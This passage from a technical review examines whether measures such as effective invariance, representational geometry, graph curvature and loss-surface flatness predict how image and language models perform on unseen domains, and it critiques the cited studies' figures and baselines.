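The penalty clearly worked here, and a little of it helped. But the best network was still very far from invariant, and increasing invariance beyond that point lowered accuracy. At the highest strength, the representation had lost nearly all information about the class as well as the domain. Invariance appears to help at a strength of 0.01 and to hurt at a strength of 1, so testing only one of them would be misleading.

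### When the unseen domain was in the pretraining data

Nearly all of these image networks start from pretrained weights, so the "unseen" domain may not be new to them. In an extreme case reported by Dong and colleagues, CLIP scored 91.1% on HAC, which includes cartoons, without any training on their data. The best method they trained with video and sound reached 71.0%, and a network trained on the test domain itself reached 92.8%. On head-camera videos of people working in kitchens, the best pretrained model reached only 39.7%, against 59.8% for ordinary training. This may be because the web has many cartoons and perhaps less footage from head-mounted cameras.

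Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether such exposure explains CLIP's success on "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They started from LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers' thresholds for 98% precision, which discarded many usable images but kept the two groups clean. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

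They then trained CLIP from scratch on only the natural images. This model did much worse on renditions than CLIP trained on the mixed data, and they conclude that in-domain examples explain a significant part of CLIP's apparent generalization.

Removing copies of the test images doesn't solve the problem. An earlier study removed them and found that CLIP still did well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection, about 12 million images, were still renditions. A network that has seen millions of other sketches can do well on the test sketches without having seen them. The test sets are impure too, and in several of them, including four of DomainNet's six styles, at least 5% of the images belong to the opposite group.

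ImageNet, the usual source of pretrained weights in DomainBed experiments, contains far fewer renditions. By the same strict standard, they make up about 0.4% of its training images, or roughly 5,000. But ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, which are one of the four "unseen" domains in PACS. With Behnam and Wang's frozen features, ordinary training scored 93.2% when photographs were held out and 37.6% when sketches were held out. The PACS average gives both scores equal weight, although only the sketches come close to testing generalization to a new domain. A penalty also has little room to improve on 93%.

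## Consistency of predictions under transformed inputs

Researchers also use "invariance" to mean that a network gives the same answer after they change a test image in a known way, for example by rotating it. This kind of invariance correlates much more strongly with accuracy on unseen data than domain invariance does.

### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, call their measure *effective invariance* (EI). Let p be the probability that a network gives its top class on an image x, and p′ the probability it gives its top class on a transformed copy x′. Then

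EI(x, x′) = √(p · p′) if the top class is the same for both, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network predicts "tumour" for a patch with probability 0.9 and "tumour" for its rotated copy with probability 0.8. EI is √0.72, or about 0.85. If the network instead predicts "healthy" for the copy with probability 0.8, EI is 0. The network's score is its average EI over all test images, which can be computed without ground-truth labels.

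Deng and colleagues rotate images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which needs no blending of neighbouring pixels, and average the three scores. They compute a separate greyscale score by removing colour and keeping brightness.

EI includes confidence because the distance between two outputs can be misleading. On hard images, a network often gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, so its outputs for the two copies of an image look alike even when the top class changes. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs had a correlation of only −0.17 with accuracy, compared with 0.93 for EI.

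### The correlation study

Deng and colleagues computed EI for 150 networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Of these, 100 used only ImageNet, 15 also learned from large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were pretrained on much larger datasets. The table gives Pearson correlations between EI and accuracy, with rank correlations in brackets. The Pearson correlations use a logit scale for accuracy, which has much the same effect as the probit scale in *Accuracy on the Line*. The ObjectNet results come from the *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance*.

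| Test set | Rotation | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.929 (0.927) | 0.868 (0.831) |
| ImageNet-V2, a reproduction | 0.938 (0.943) | 0.900 (0.876) |
| ImageNet-S, sketches | 0.915 (0.897) | 0.841 (0.825) |
| ImageNet-R, renditions | 0.928 (0.846) | 0.940 (0.900) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50 | 0.910 (0.778) | 0.880 (0.703) |
| ObjectNet, objects at varied angles and in varied settings | 0.982 (0.975) | 0.964 (0.951) |

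The result also held for 90 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with rank correlations for rotation between 0.905 and 0.934 on three test sets. For 30 fine-tuned networks on iWildCam, a wildlife-camera dataset, the supplement reports 0.902 (rank correlation 0.915).

These figures are far above the 0.151 rank correlation that Vedantam and colleagues found for H-divergence, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Vedantam and colleagues varied training settings within a few architectures, whereas the ImageNet networks range from the old VGG design to large modern transformers. Networks are easier to rank when their quality varies this much.

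Deng and colleagues also held the network fixed and varied the test set. Across the corrupted versions of ImageNet in ImageNet-C, each of three networks was more accurate where its EI was higher, with correlations above 0.93. This correlation could help a hospital decide whether to trust a network it already has, which is a different problem from choosing among several.

### Consistent predictions and invariant features

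EI differs from domain invariance in three ways. It compares a network's outputs rather than the feature distributions used to measure domain distinguishability. It tests the network under a transformation the researcher chose, but the differences between hospitals are unknown and may have many causes. It also uses images from the test domain, while a forecast from d0′ uses only the training domains.

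A network can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier example, one feature records tumour and another records the stain. If the label classifier ignores the stain, it may make exactly the same predictions for greyscale copies as for the originals, even though a probe identifies the hospital every time.

The red and green digits show the opposite case. A network that uses only colour passes a domain probe, but swapping the two colours would flip all of its predictions and give an EI of 0. This test reveals the problem, but a researcher would have to suspect that the network relies on colour before choosing to swap the colours.

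Rotating the digits would not reveal that a network relies on colour. Colour matches the label in 85% of the training examples on average, so a well-calibrated network that uses only colour has a confidence of 0.85. Rotation does not change a digit's colour, so the network's EI is also 0.85, even in the test domain, where its predictions are wrong 90% of the time. A network that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in that domain. If its confidence matches its accuracy, its EI is at most 0.75, so the colour network has the higher EI despite being less accurate.

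Choosing a transformation therefore means making an assumption about what will change in the new domain. The ImageNet results are also consistent with this, since greyscale EI correlates better with accuracy on renditions, where colours are often unusual, than on ordinary validation images. For tumour slides, a simulated change of stain would probably be more informative than a rotation.

### Neighbourhood invariance

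Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) proposed a related measure, *neighbourhood invariance*, in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*. It measures how often the predicted labels agree across many transformed copies of each test input. If a network labels seven of ten copies of a patch "tumour" and three "healthy", the score for that patch is 0.7. Unlike EI, the score does not depend on the network's confidence, so a label it barely prefers counts as much as one it is certain of. Ng and colleagues applied the measure to images, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and reported strong correlations with accuracy on new domains.

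Later evidence is less favourable. Yu and colleagues benchmarked ten predictors, including neighbourhood invariance, and most did much worse on natural shifts than on synthetic corruptions. Synthetic corruptions suit this kind of measure because blurring or recolouring an image resembles the transformations used to compute the score, whereas images from a new hospital may differ in ways that no standard transformation imitates.

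Agreement without confidence also gave mixed results in Deng and colleagues' comparison. Counting how often the predicted class stayed the same after rotation gave a higher rank correlation than EI on the ImageNet validation images (0.973 against 0.927) and a slightly higher one on ImageNet-R (0.870 against 0.846). The correlation was lower than EI's on sketches (0.801 against 0.897) and on CINIC-10, a harder dataset related to CIFAR-10 (0.637 against 0.905).

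### How much comes from accuracy and confidence

Accurate networks must be fairly consistent. If a network is right on 90% of the original images and 80% of the rotated copies, it must be right on both versions of at least 70% of the images, and its two predictions for each of those images are the same. Low accuracy barely constrains consistency. A network that is right 15% of the time on both sets could give the same prediction for both versions of almost all the images or almost none.

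Many networks scored in this low range on ImageNet-A and a heavily blurred version of ImageNet, with 83 of the 150 below 20%. On these datasets, the points for most networks trained only on ImageNet were scattered, and the linear trend came mainly from networks trained on more data, which had both higher accuracy and higher EI. So part of the overall correlation reflects a difference between groups of networks, and training data could be the cause of both the higher accuracy and the higher EI.

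Source accuracy could play the same role. Suppose it had a correlation of 0.95 with both EI and accuracy on new data, and that EI and accuracy on new data were otherwise unrelated. EI would have a correlation of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 with accuracy on new data, even though it added no information beyond source accuracy. The 2022 paper and its supplement report no analysis that controls for source accuracy. Source accuracy alone would probably have predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 better than EI did, since *Accuracy on the Line* found an almost perfect linear fit between the two accuracies.

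Source accuracy is a weaker baseline when some candidate models never trained on the source data. *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (2024) ranked 173 ImageNet networks and 89 vision-language models such as CLIP. The average rank correlation with accuracy on six shifted test sets was 0.627 for accuracy on ImageNet's validation set and 0.810 for average confidence on the test images. The paper doesn't test EI, but the result shows why a measure computed on the test images could be useful.

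*Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares EI with average confidence and with average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC, the threshold method from the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source validation images above it equals the network's source accuracy, so it uses both source accuracy and confidence. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with accuracy across 140 networks on the ImageNet sets, 101 on the CIFAR-10 sets and 35 on iWildCam.

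| Test set | EI | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.884 | 0.501 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.645 | 0.464 | 0.436 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.814 | 0.625 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-S | 0.853 | 0.711 | 0.915 |
| ObjectNet | 0.949 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-Blur | 0.831 | 0.730 | 0.867 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.936 | 0.887 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.905 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| iWildCam | 0.362 | 0.445 | 0.526 |

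EI beats average confidence on all six ImageNet test sets, so checking agreement must add something to confidence there. But ATC, which needs no transformed images, does better than EI on seven of the nine sets, though its lead on CINIC-10 is very small. A direct test would be to predict accuracy on new data from source accuracy and EI together, as Vedantam and colleagues did with their measures, and see how much EI improves the prediction.

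### Conflicting results on wildlife cameras

EI's rank correlation on iWildCam is 0.915 in the 2022 supplement and 0.362 in Liu and colleagues' table. The two studies used different sets of networks. They also measured performance differently. The supplement used the macro F1 score, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones, while Liu and colleagues used ordinary accuracy.

The two may also have computed EI differently. Liu and colleagues describe it as the product of the two confidences, with no square root. An illustration in the 2022 paper also seems to omit the square root, because it gives an EI of 0.112 for two agreeing predictions among four classes. The published formula can't give a value below 0.25 in that case, because the top class must have a probability of at least 0.25.

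The choice of performance metric may matter most. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu et al., 2025) also used macro F1 on iWildCam and found a rank correlation of 0.912 for average confidence alone across 66 networks. EI's figure in the supplement is nearly the same, so agreement under rotation may have added very little to confidence there.

### Confident, consistent and wrong

A network that labels every patch "healthy" with complete confidence has an EI of 1, just as a collapsed representation satisfies every test of domain invariance. Milder versions of this problem occur when a network overpredicts a few classes in a new domain.

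Deng, Tu and colleagues look for this by also measuring how widely predictions spread across the classes. Their preferred score, the *nuclear norm*, is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, scaled so that its maximum is 1. With two classes, a network that confidently labels half the patches "tumour" and half "healthy" scores 1, while one that confidently labels them all "healthy" scores 0.71. EI and average confidence can be 1 for both networks.

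For 45 networks on Camelyon17, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.192 with performance at the new hospital, compared with 0.772 for the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm's result is striking because source accuracy barely predicts that performance. It needs replication, though, because the 2024 and 2025 papers both used 45 networks but report some different Camelyon17 figures, such as −0.111 and 0.111 for ATC. Camelyon17's balanced classes also favour the nuclear norm, which became less reliable in the 2025 paper's tests with severe class imbalance. Neither the 2022 study nor Liu and colleagues tested EI on Camelyon17.

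Making a network more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate either. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigned a small vision transformer so that shifting an image horizontally or vertically would hardly affect the model's output. The table shows ImageNet results in per cent, including those for another redesign called APS.

| Network | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by a random whole-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift |
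|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 83.7 | 50.9 |
| APS | 68.4 | 100.0 | 68.4 |
| Alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 69.9 |

Consistency rose by more than 15 points, while ordinary accuracy barely changed. The benefit appeared when an adversary could choose the shift, which is the change the redesign targets. Deng and colleagues anticipated this limit when they warned that networks built to be rotation-invariant might not follow the trend they had found for rotation.

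### Spotting individual errors

A hospital might also want to use consistency to decide which patches a pathologist should check. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes to each image, including small rotations, blur and noise. They scored each prediction by how often the label stayed the same and how little the confidence changed. On clean images, this score was worse at detecting errors than confidence alone in every family of networks. For one group of networks, it also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

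Their explanation starts from the logits, the class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits, and let Δ be the vector of changes in the logits when the image changes. The label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

For example, if the top two logits are 3 and 1, the change must close a gap of 2. The smallest such change lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1, so ‖Δ‖ = √2. Predictions with a large gap therefore rarely flip under mild transformations, and the gap can already be computed from the original output. Consistency adds information only if the logits of wrong predictions move further than those of right predictions with the same gap. On clean images, the size of the movement barely separated wrong from right predictions, with a score of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

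Consistency helped when something had distorted the model's confidence. It beat the logit gap on images with added noise, and its score for separating clean images from adversarially altered ones was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. But the gain under noise did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of shift. On one set of retinal scans, many wrong predictions stayed the same when the inputs were transformed, even after the researchers had trained the whole network on that task.

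These results don't contradict the correlations for EI, because a measure can rank networks well without identifying which of their predictions are wrong. The transformations also differ. Turning a photograph upside down is a much larger change than rotating it slightly, and it may test how well a network handles unfamiliar images in general.

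## Geometry of features and flatness of the loss as predictors

Effective invariance and the confidence scores need images from the new domain, which are unavailable during training. Other proposed predictors use only data from the training domains. Some measure the shape that a class's examples form in the representation, and others measure how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

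### Classes as clouds of points

The images of one class form a cloud of points in the last hidden layer. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, argue that the shape of these clouds on familiar data predicts performance on unfamiliar data better than accuracy does. They compare such measures to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before anyone understood the biology.

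The simplest measure of shape is the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions a cloud spreads out in:

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the cloud along its i-th principal axis. A cloud with equal variance along four axes scores 4. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the score is 1.06, because the cloud is nearly a line.

This treats each class separately. Chou and colleagues prefer measures that also reflect how hard the classes are to tell apart. Take the clouds of P classes, project them onto a random subspace, and check whether a linear classifier can still separate them. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. Then

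N = P · D / [Ψ · (1 + R⁻²)],

where

- D is the *effective dimension*, the number of directions in which the clouds vary, with extra weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes;
- R is the effective radius, roughly the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin;
- Ψ is the *effective utility*, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a network squeezes its clouds without making the classes easier to separate.

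For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is 20/1.8, or about 11. Halving D halves N, so flatter clouds make the training classes easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues found that networks with a higher effective dimension and utility did better on new classes. This doesn't follow from the formula, because a high dimension makes the training classes harder to separate. They attribute it to overspecialization, in which a network with very compressed clouds has kept only the few features its training task needed. If a network maps every dog to nearly the same point, it can separate dogs from cats very well, but no classifier on top of it can tell a poodle from a beagle. A higher dimension isn't always better, because untrained networks have high-dimensional clouds too. The measures are meant for comparing trained networks of similar source accuracy.

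### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks

For the main experiments, Chou and colleagues trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds, for a total of 48 networks per architecture and optimizer. All fitted more than 99% of the training data and scored between 88% and 95% on CIFAR-10 test images. Chou and colleagues then froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100, and used the classifier's test accuracy as the measure of generalization.

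Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio correlated strongly with that accuracy across architectures, while source accuracy correlated weakly and inconsistently. Two older measures of compression were less dependable. *Numerical rank* is the number of directions in which a class's variance is at least a thousandth of its maximum. It worked in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. *Neural collapse* is the tendency of each class to shrink to a single point late in training, and it is usually scored by comparing the variance within classes with the variance between them. That score's correlations with accuracy were weaker or less consistent.

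Learning rate and weight decay could have affected both the shape of the clouds and the transfer accuracy, so the correlations might not hold for networks that differ in other ways. A second test used networks that other people had trained, covering 20 architectures from the PyTorch library with two sets of ImageNet weights each. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with the higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction if either difference was within the estimation error.

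The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper's text gives 15 as the number of architectures with a prediction, but its table lists 14, which is also what 126 comparisons on nine datasets imply. Chou and colleagues put the success rate of ImageNet accuracy at 37%. That figure matches 67 of 180, so it probably covers all 20 architectures. Their table also allows a comparison on the same 126 cases:

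| Rule for choosing the weights | Right out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy, which means always the newer weights | 40 (32%) |

(In one case, the two sets of weights tied.)

The result looks much less impressive when compared with the middle row. For 13 of the 14 architectures, the geometric measures favoured the older weights, so they made the same predictions as a rule that always picks the older weights without examining the network. Their only advantage over that rule comes from one architecture, a Wide ResNet, for which they favoured the newer weights and were right on eight of nine datasets. The newer weights often come from training recipes with extra augmentation or regularization. If one technique common to these recipes both compresses the clouds and hurts transfer, most of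 the 126 comparisons are repeated tests of that technique. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to one family, RegNet.

Still, source accuracy was a poor predictor of target accuracy here. One RegNet gained 2.3 points on ImageNet with the newer weights, but its accuracy on aircraft fell from 44.3% to 28.3%.

The geometric measures did badly on two large vision transformers, predicting correctly on only one of nine datasets for ViT-H/14 and four of nine for ViT-L/16. Judging by their names, the older weights probably came from training only a linear classifier on ImageNet, and the newer ones from training the whole network. Training the whole network reduced the effective dimension of ViT-L/16 from 9.56 to 6.49, the largest drop in the table, yet accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, rose from 58.4% to 66.2%. A lower effective dimension therefore doesn't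 always mean that a network has lost something useful.

The choice of measure seems to matter less than the general idea. Other measures, alone or in pairs, were right between 62% and 76% of the time. These included neural collapse and numerical rank, and some slightly beat the pair Chou and colleagues chose.

### New classes and familiar ones

The target tasks in these tests have new classes, and each gets a new linear classifier trained on labelled target data. By contrast, a tumour detector at a new hospital keeps its two classes and its old classifier. In terms of the four-part split of the error, a newly trained classifier shows roughly whether the new data are separable, but not whether the old classifier's boundary is in the right place.

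Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with the same classes and the original classifier. This test is much closer to domain generalization, and source accuracy was the strongest predictor, though not for every corruption. They conclude that the link between compressed clouds and poor generalization is specific to new classes. Camelyon17 might be an exception, since inseparability was the largest part of the error there for networks that performed well, but Chou and colleagues didn't test it.

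Even for new classes, an earlier study gives reason for caution. Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, studied networks that place similar images close together, so that a user can search for pictures of a bird species or product that was absent from training. Earlier work had linked four properties of the features to performance on the standard data splits:

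- the distance between class centres;
- the distance between examples of the same class;
- the ratio of these two distances;
- how evenly the variance spreads over different directions, which is close in spirit to the participation ratio.

Milbich and colleagues moved classes between the training and test sets to build eight or nine splits of increasing difficulty for each of three datasets, and compared representative training methods on every split. Hardly any property they measured kept a consistent relation with performance as the shift changed. Their networks have no label classifier, so the result doesn't directly contradict Chou and colleagues, but it shows that a correlation found on one standard split can easily disappear on others.

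### Graph measures and the problem of drift

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) keep the classes fixed and ask which checkpoint of a training run will do best on shifted data. For each class, they build a graph that links two images if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours in the representation, and they give links between closer images more weight.

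Their first measure, *spectral complexity*, is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where W holds the link weights and D (here a matrix) holds each image's total link weight. It is higher for graphs with more alternative routes between points, after an adjustment for how many links each point has. Three points in a chain have eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, so the complexity is log 2, or 0.69. Joining the ends to make a triangle changes the eigenvalues to 0, 1.5 and 1.5 and raises the complexity to 0.81.

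The other measure is *Ollivier-Ricci curvature*. For two linked images u and v, it is

κ(u, v) = 1 − W₁ / d(u, v),

where d is their distance in the graph and W₁ is the average distance one has to move the neighbours of u to turn them into the neighbours of v. If u and v are one step apart and W₁ is 0.4, the curvature is 0.6. If W₁ is 1.2, it is −0.2. High curvature therefore means that nearby images share most of their neighbourhood.

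Some published values of spectral complexity don't fit the definition. The eigenvalues of L add up to the number of points, and ln λ is never more than λ − 1, so the complexity can't exceed the number of separate pieces in the graph. Hazratian and Zia report a value of 1,002 for one setting of k, which would require the average class to break into more than a thousand pieces. That is hard to believe, so they may have used a different Laplacian in practice.

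The main experiment used checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the checkpoints matched their ranking by accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs.

| Measure on familiar data | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly the features spread over directions) | 0.93 |
| Feature norm (the average length of the feature vectors) | −0.91 |
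| Spectral complexity | −0.88 |
| Heat trace, another summary of the eigenvalues | 0.84 |
| Curvature | 0.68 |

Feature norm and anisotropy both did better than either measure from Hazratian and Zia, who nevertheless conclude that their measures capture structure that norm-based measures miss. Feature norm can be computed in one line of code, without a graph.

A bigger problem, which affects every row of the table, is that many quantities drift steadily in one direction during training. Weights grow, features change length and cluster more tightly by class, and accuracy on similar photographs tends to rise. Any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate strongly, even if they have no other connection. If two measures each follow a linear trend that accounts for 90% of their variance, and the rest is random fluctuation, their correlation will be about 0.9 even if the fluctuations are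 unrelated. The published p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹⁵, don't rule this out, because they treat successive checkpoints as independent observations.

The obvious baseline is the epoch number. Hazratian and Zia tested checkpoint selection on two kinds of shifted data, and on one of them, the CIFAR images, always taking the last epoch would have been the best possible rule:

| Rule | Shifted CIFAR images: epoch chosen and accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet-C: epoch chosen and accuracy |
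|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 199; 89.75% | 40; 33.01% |
| Lowest spectral complexity | 199; 89.75% | 20; 32.49% |
| Highest curvature | 60; 71.25% | 60; 32.46% |
| Both combined | 160; 86.25% | 60; 32.46% |

Choosing a checkpoint by spectral complexity did no better on the CIFAR images than using the final checkpoint, and choosing by curvature would have been 18.5 points worse. The second column is puzzling because the checkpoint with the lowest complexity is epoch 199 in one test and epoch 20 in the other. It should be the same in both, since Hazratian and Zia describe the checkpoints as the same and compute complexity from CIFAR-10 images alone.

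Shuffling the labels or features, or rewiring the graph, destroyed or reversed the correlations, while rotating the feature space largely preserved them. These controls are useful because they show that the measures depend on how images of a class are arranged, but that arrangement could still simply change steadily with training. A better test would remove the trend first and then check whether unusually low complexity for a given epoch goes with unusually high accuracy, or would compare finished networks from many runs. The same concern and tests apply to domain distinguishability whenever it falls steadily over a run.

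### Flat minima

A network is in a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Intuitively, this might help because new data shift the loss surface slightly, and that shift raises the network's loss less in a flat minimum than in a sharp one.

*SWAD* (2021) brought this idea to domain generalization, with a method that finds flatter minima than ordinary weight averaging. The method outperformed existing ones on five benchmarks, and combining it with some of them improved results further. This is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence that flatness predicts out-of-distribution generalization, because averaging weights may help for other reasons.

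Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, supply some theory. They divide the possible inputs into K cells and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ source training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n].

Here M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of examples from each domain, and ε is the most that the loss can vary within a cell. The distance d is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the two domains' shares of examples in that cell. With two cells, a source split of 50/50 and a target split of 60/40 give d = 0.2.

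Zou and colleagues connect flatness to ε by proving an upper bound on ε that rises with sharpness. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer and random, fixed first-layer weights, and it requires further assumptions. They define sharpness as the squared length of the trained weights times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions.

Flatness therefore limits the damage from changes small enough to keep an image in its cell. If a new hospital's stain moves its patches into cells that contain few training patches, d rises, and flatness does not reduce that term. The bound is also too loose to rank networks. Its last term alone is 0.20 with K = 1,000 (as in one of the paper's experiments), 300,000 examples per domain, losses of at most 1 and δ = 0.05.

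Zou and colleagues also trained small networks on Rotated MNIST, using four methods with six seeds each, and found that flatter networks were more accurate on unseen angles. They rescaled the sharpness values to make the methods comparable before plotting the results together, so the plot is weak evidence that sharpness can be used to compare networks from different methods. Sharpness was one of the weakest predictors in the much larger study by Vedantam and colleagues, which included the same dataset.

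These weak results may arise because simple measures of sharpness depend on how a network is parameterized. For example, a network that computes u·v·x gives the same outputs with weights u = v = 1 as with u = 10, v = 0.1. But with suitably scaled data, the trace of the Hessian is u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. *Adaptive sharpness* avoids this problem by scaling the change made to each weight in proportion to the weight's size.

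Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness is a better predictor in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, and found that it mostly isn't. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with error was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary images and on shifted ones (sketches, renditions and deliberately difficult photographs). A negative correlation means that flatter networks made more errors. Among 72 versions of CLIP, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet, flatter networks were consistently worse on the shifted images.

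The learning rate probably explains the reversal. High learning rates tend to produce flatter minima. When researchers train a network from scratch, a high rate can also improve generalization, so flatter minima go with higher accuracy. When they fine-tune CLIP, a high rate moves the network further from the features it learned in pretraining on a far larger and more varied dataset, so flatter minima go with lower accuracy on shifted images. In both cases, sharpness mainly reflects the learning rate, which the researcher already knows.

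Results for smaller networks fit this account. Among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with ordinary test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the calculation normalized the outputs. The relation was even less clear on corrupted images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also use a simple regression model to show why no single definition of sharpness can work everywhere. In this model, one form of average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the matching worst-case form equals the largest absolute coefficient. The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) by average sharpness (1 versus 2) but sharper by worst-case sharpness (1 versus 0.5). Which solution generalizes better depends on whether the true relationship involves one input or all four, and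 neither definition takes that into account.

Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, confirmed the reversal for nine fine-tuned CLIP networks on ImageNet-A. The study also averaged the weights of fine-tuned networks with those of the original CLIP, which improves accuracy on shifted images only in some cases. Sharpness within single layers tracked the outcome better than overall sharpness. Where averaging failed, at least one layer had almost zero sharpness. But calculating layer sharpness requires the loss on the shifted images, and therefore their labels, so it can't serve as a forecast. The layer-by-layer analysis also covers only four networks.

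### Language models

Flatness is no better a predictor for text. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But on one part of HANS, a test set where shortcuts such as counting shared words lead to wrong answers, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

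In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had more success on a similar problem by looking for a specific pattern. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which were absent from training. Nearly all the networks classified at least 99% of strings like those in training correctly, but on the new strings some followed the counting rule, some the nesting rule, and a few checked only the first bracket.

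To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads, the components that control how much each position in the text draws on every other position. Some heads detected where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones in familiar strings, which the nesting rule forbids. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. The heads added predictive information beyond the training settings, which answers the objection that undermines many of the results on flatness.

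The same approach worked for 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front both give the right question for "The dog will chase the cat that can run", but only the second rule works for "The dog that can bark will sleep". Networks with an attention head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences tended to use the second rule on new ones.

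These heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced all heads in the bracket networks to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head got worse at the nesting rule, but networks with the other type got better, so the second type had been interfering with the rule it predicted. The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test on familiar data would have shown almost none of this. Causal evidence can still be useful. Li and colleagues also cite Huang and others, who found that features with a causal role predicted language models' errors under simulated shifts better than features without one.

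Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could look for a head that matched one of them. They could also check the link across hundreds of networks. For a tumour detector, researchers might suspect that the network relies on the stain, but they can't list every rule that fits the training hospitals and fails at a new hospital.
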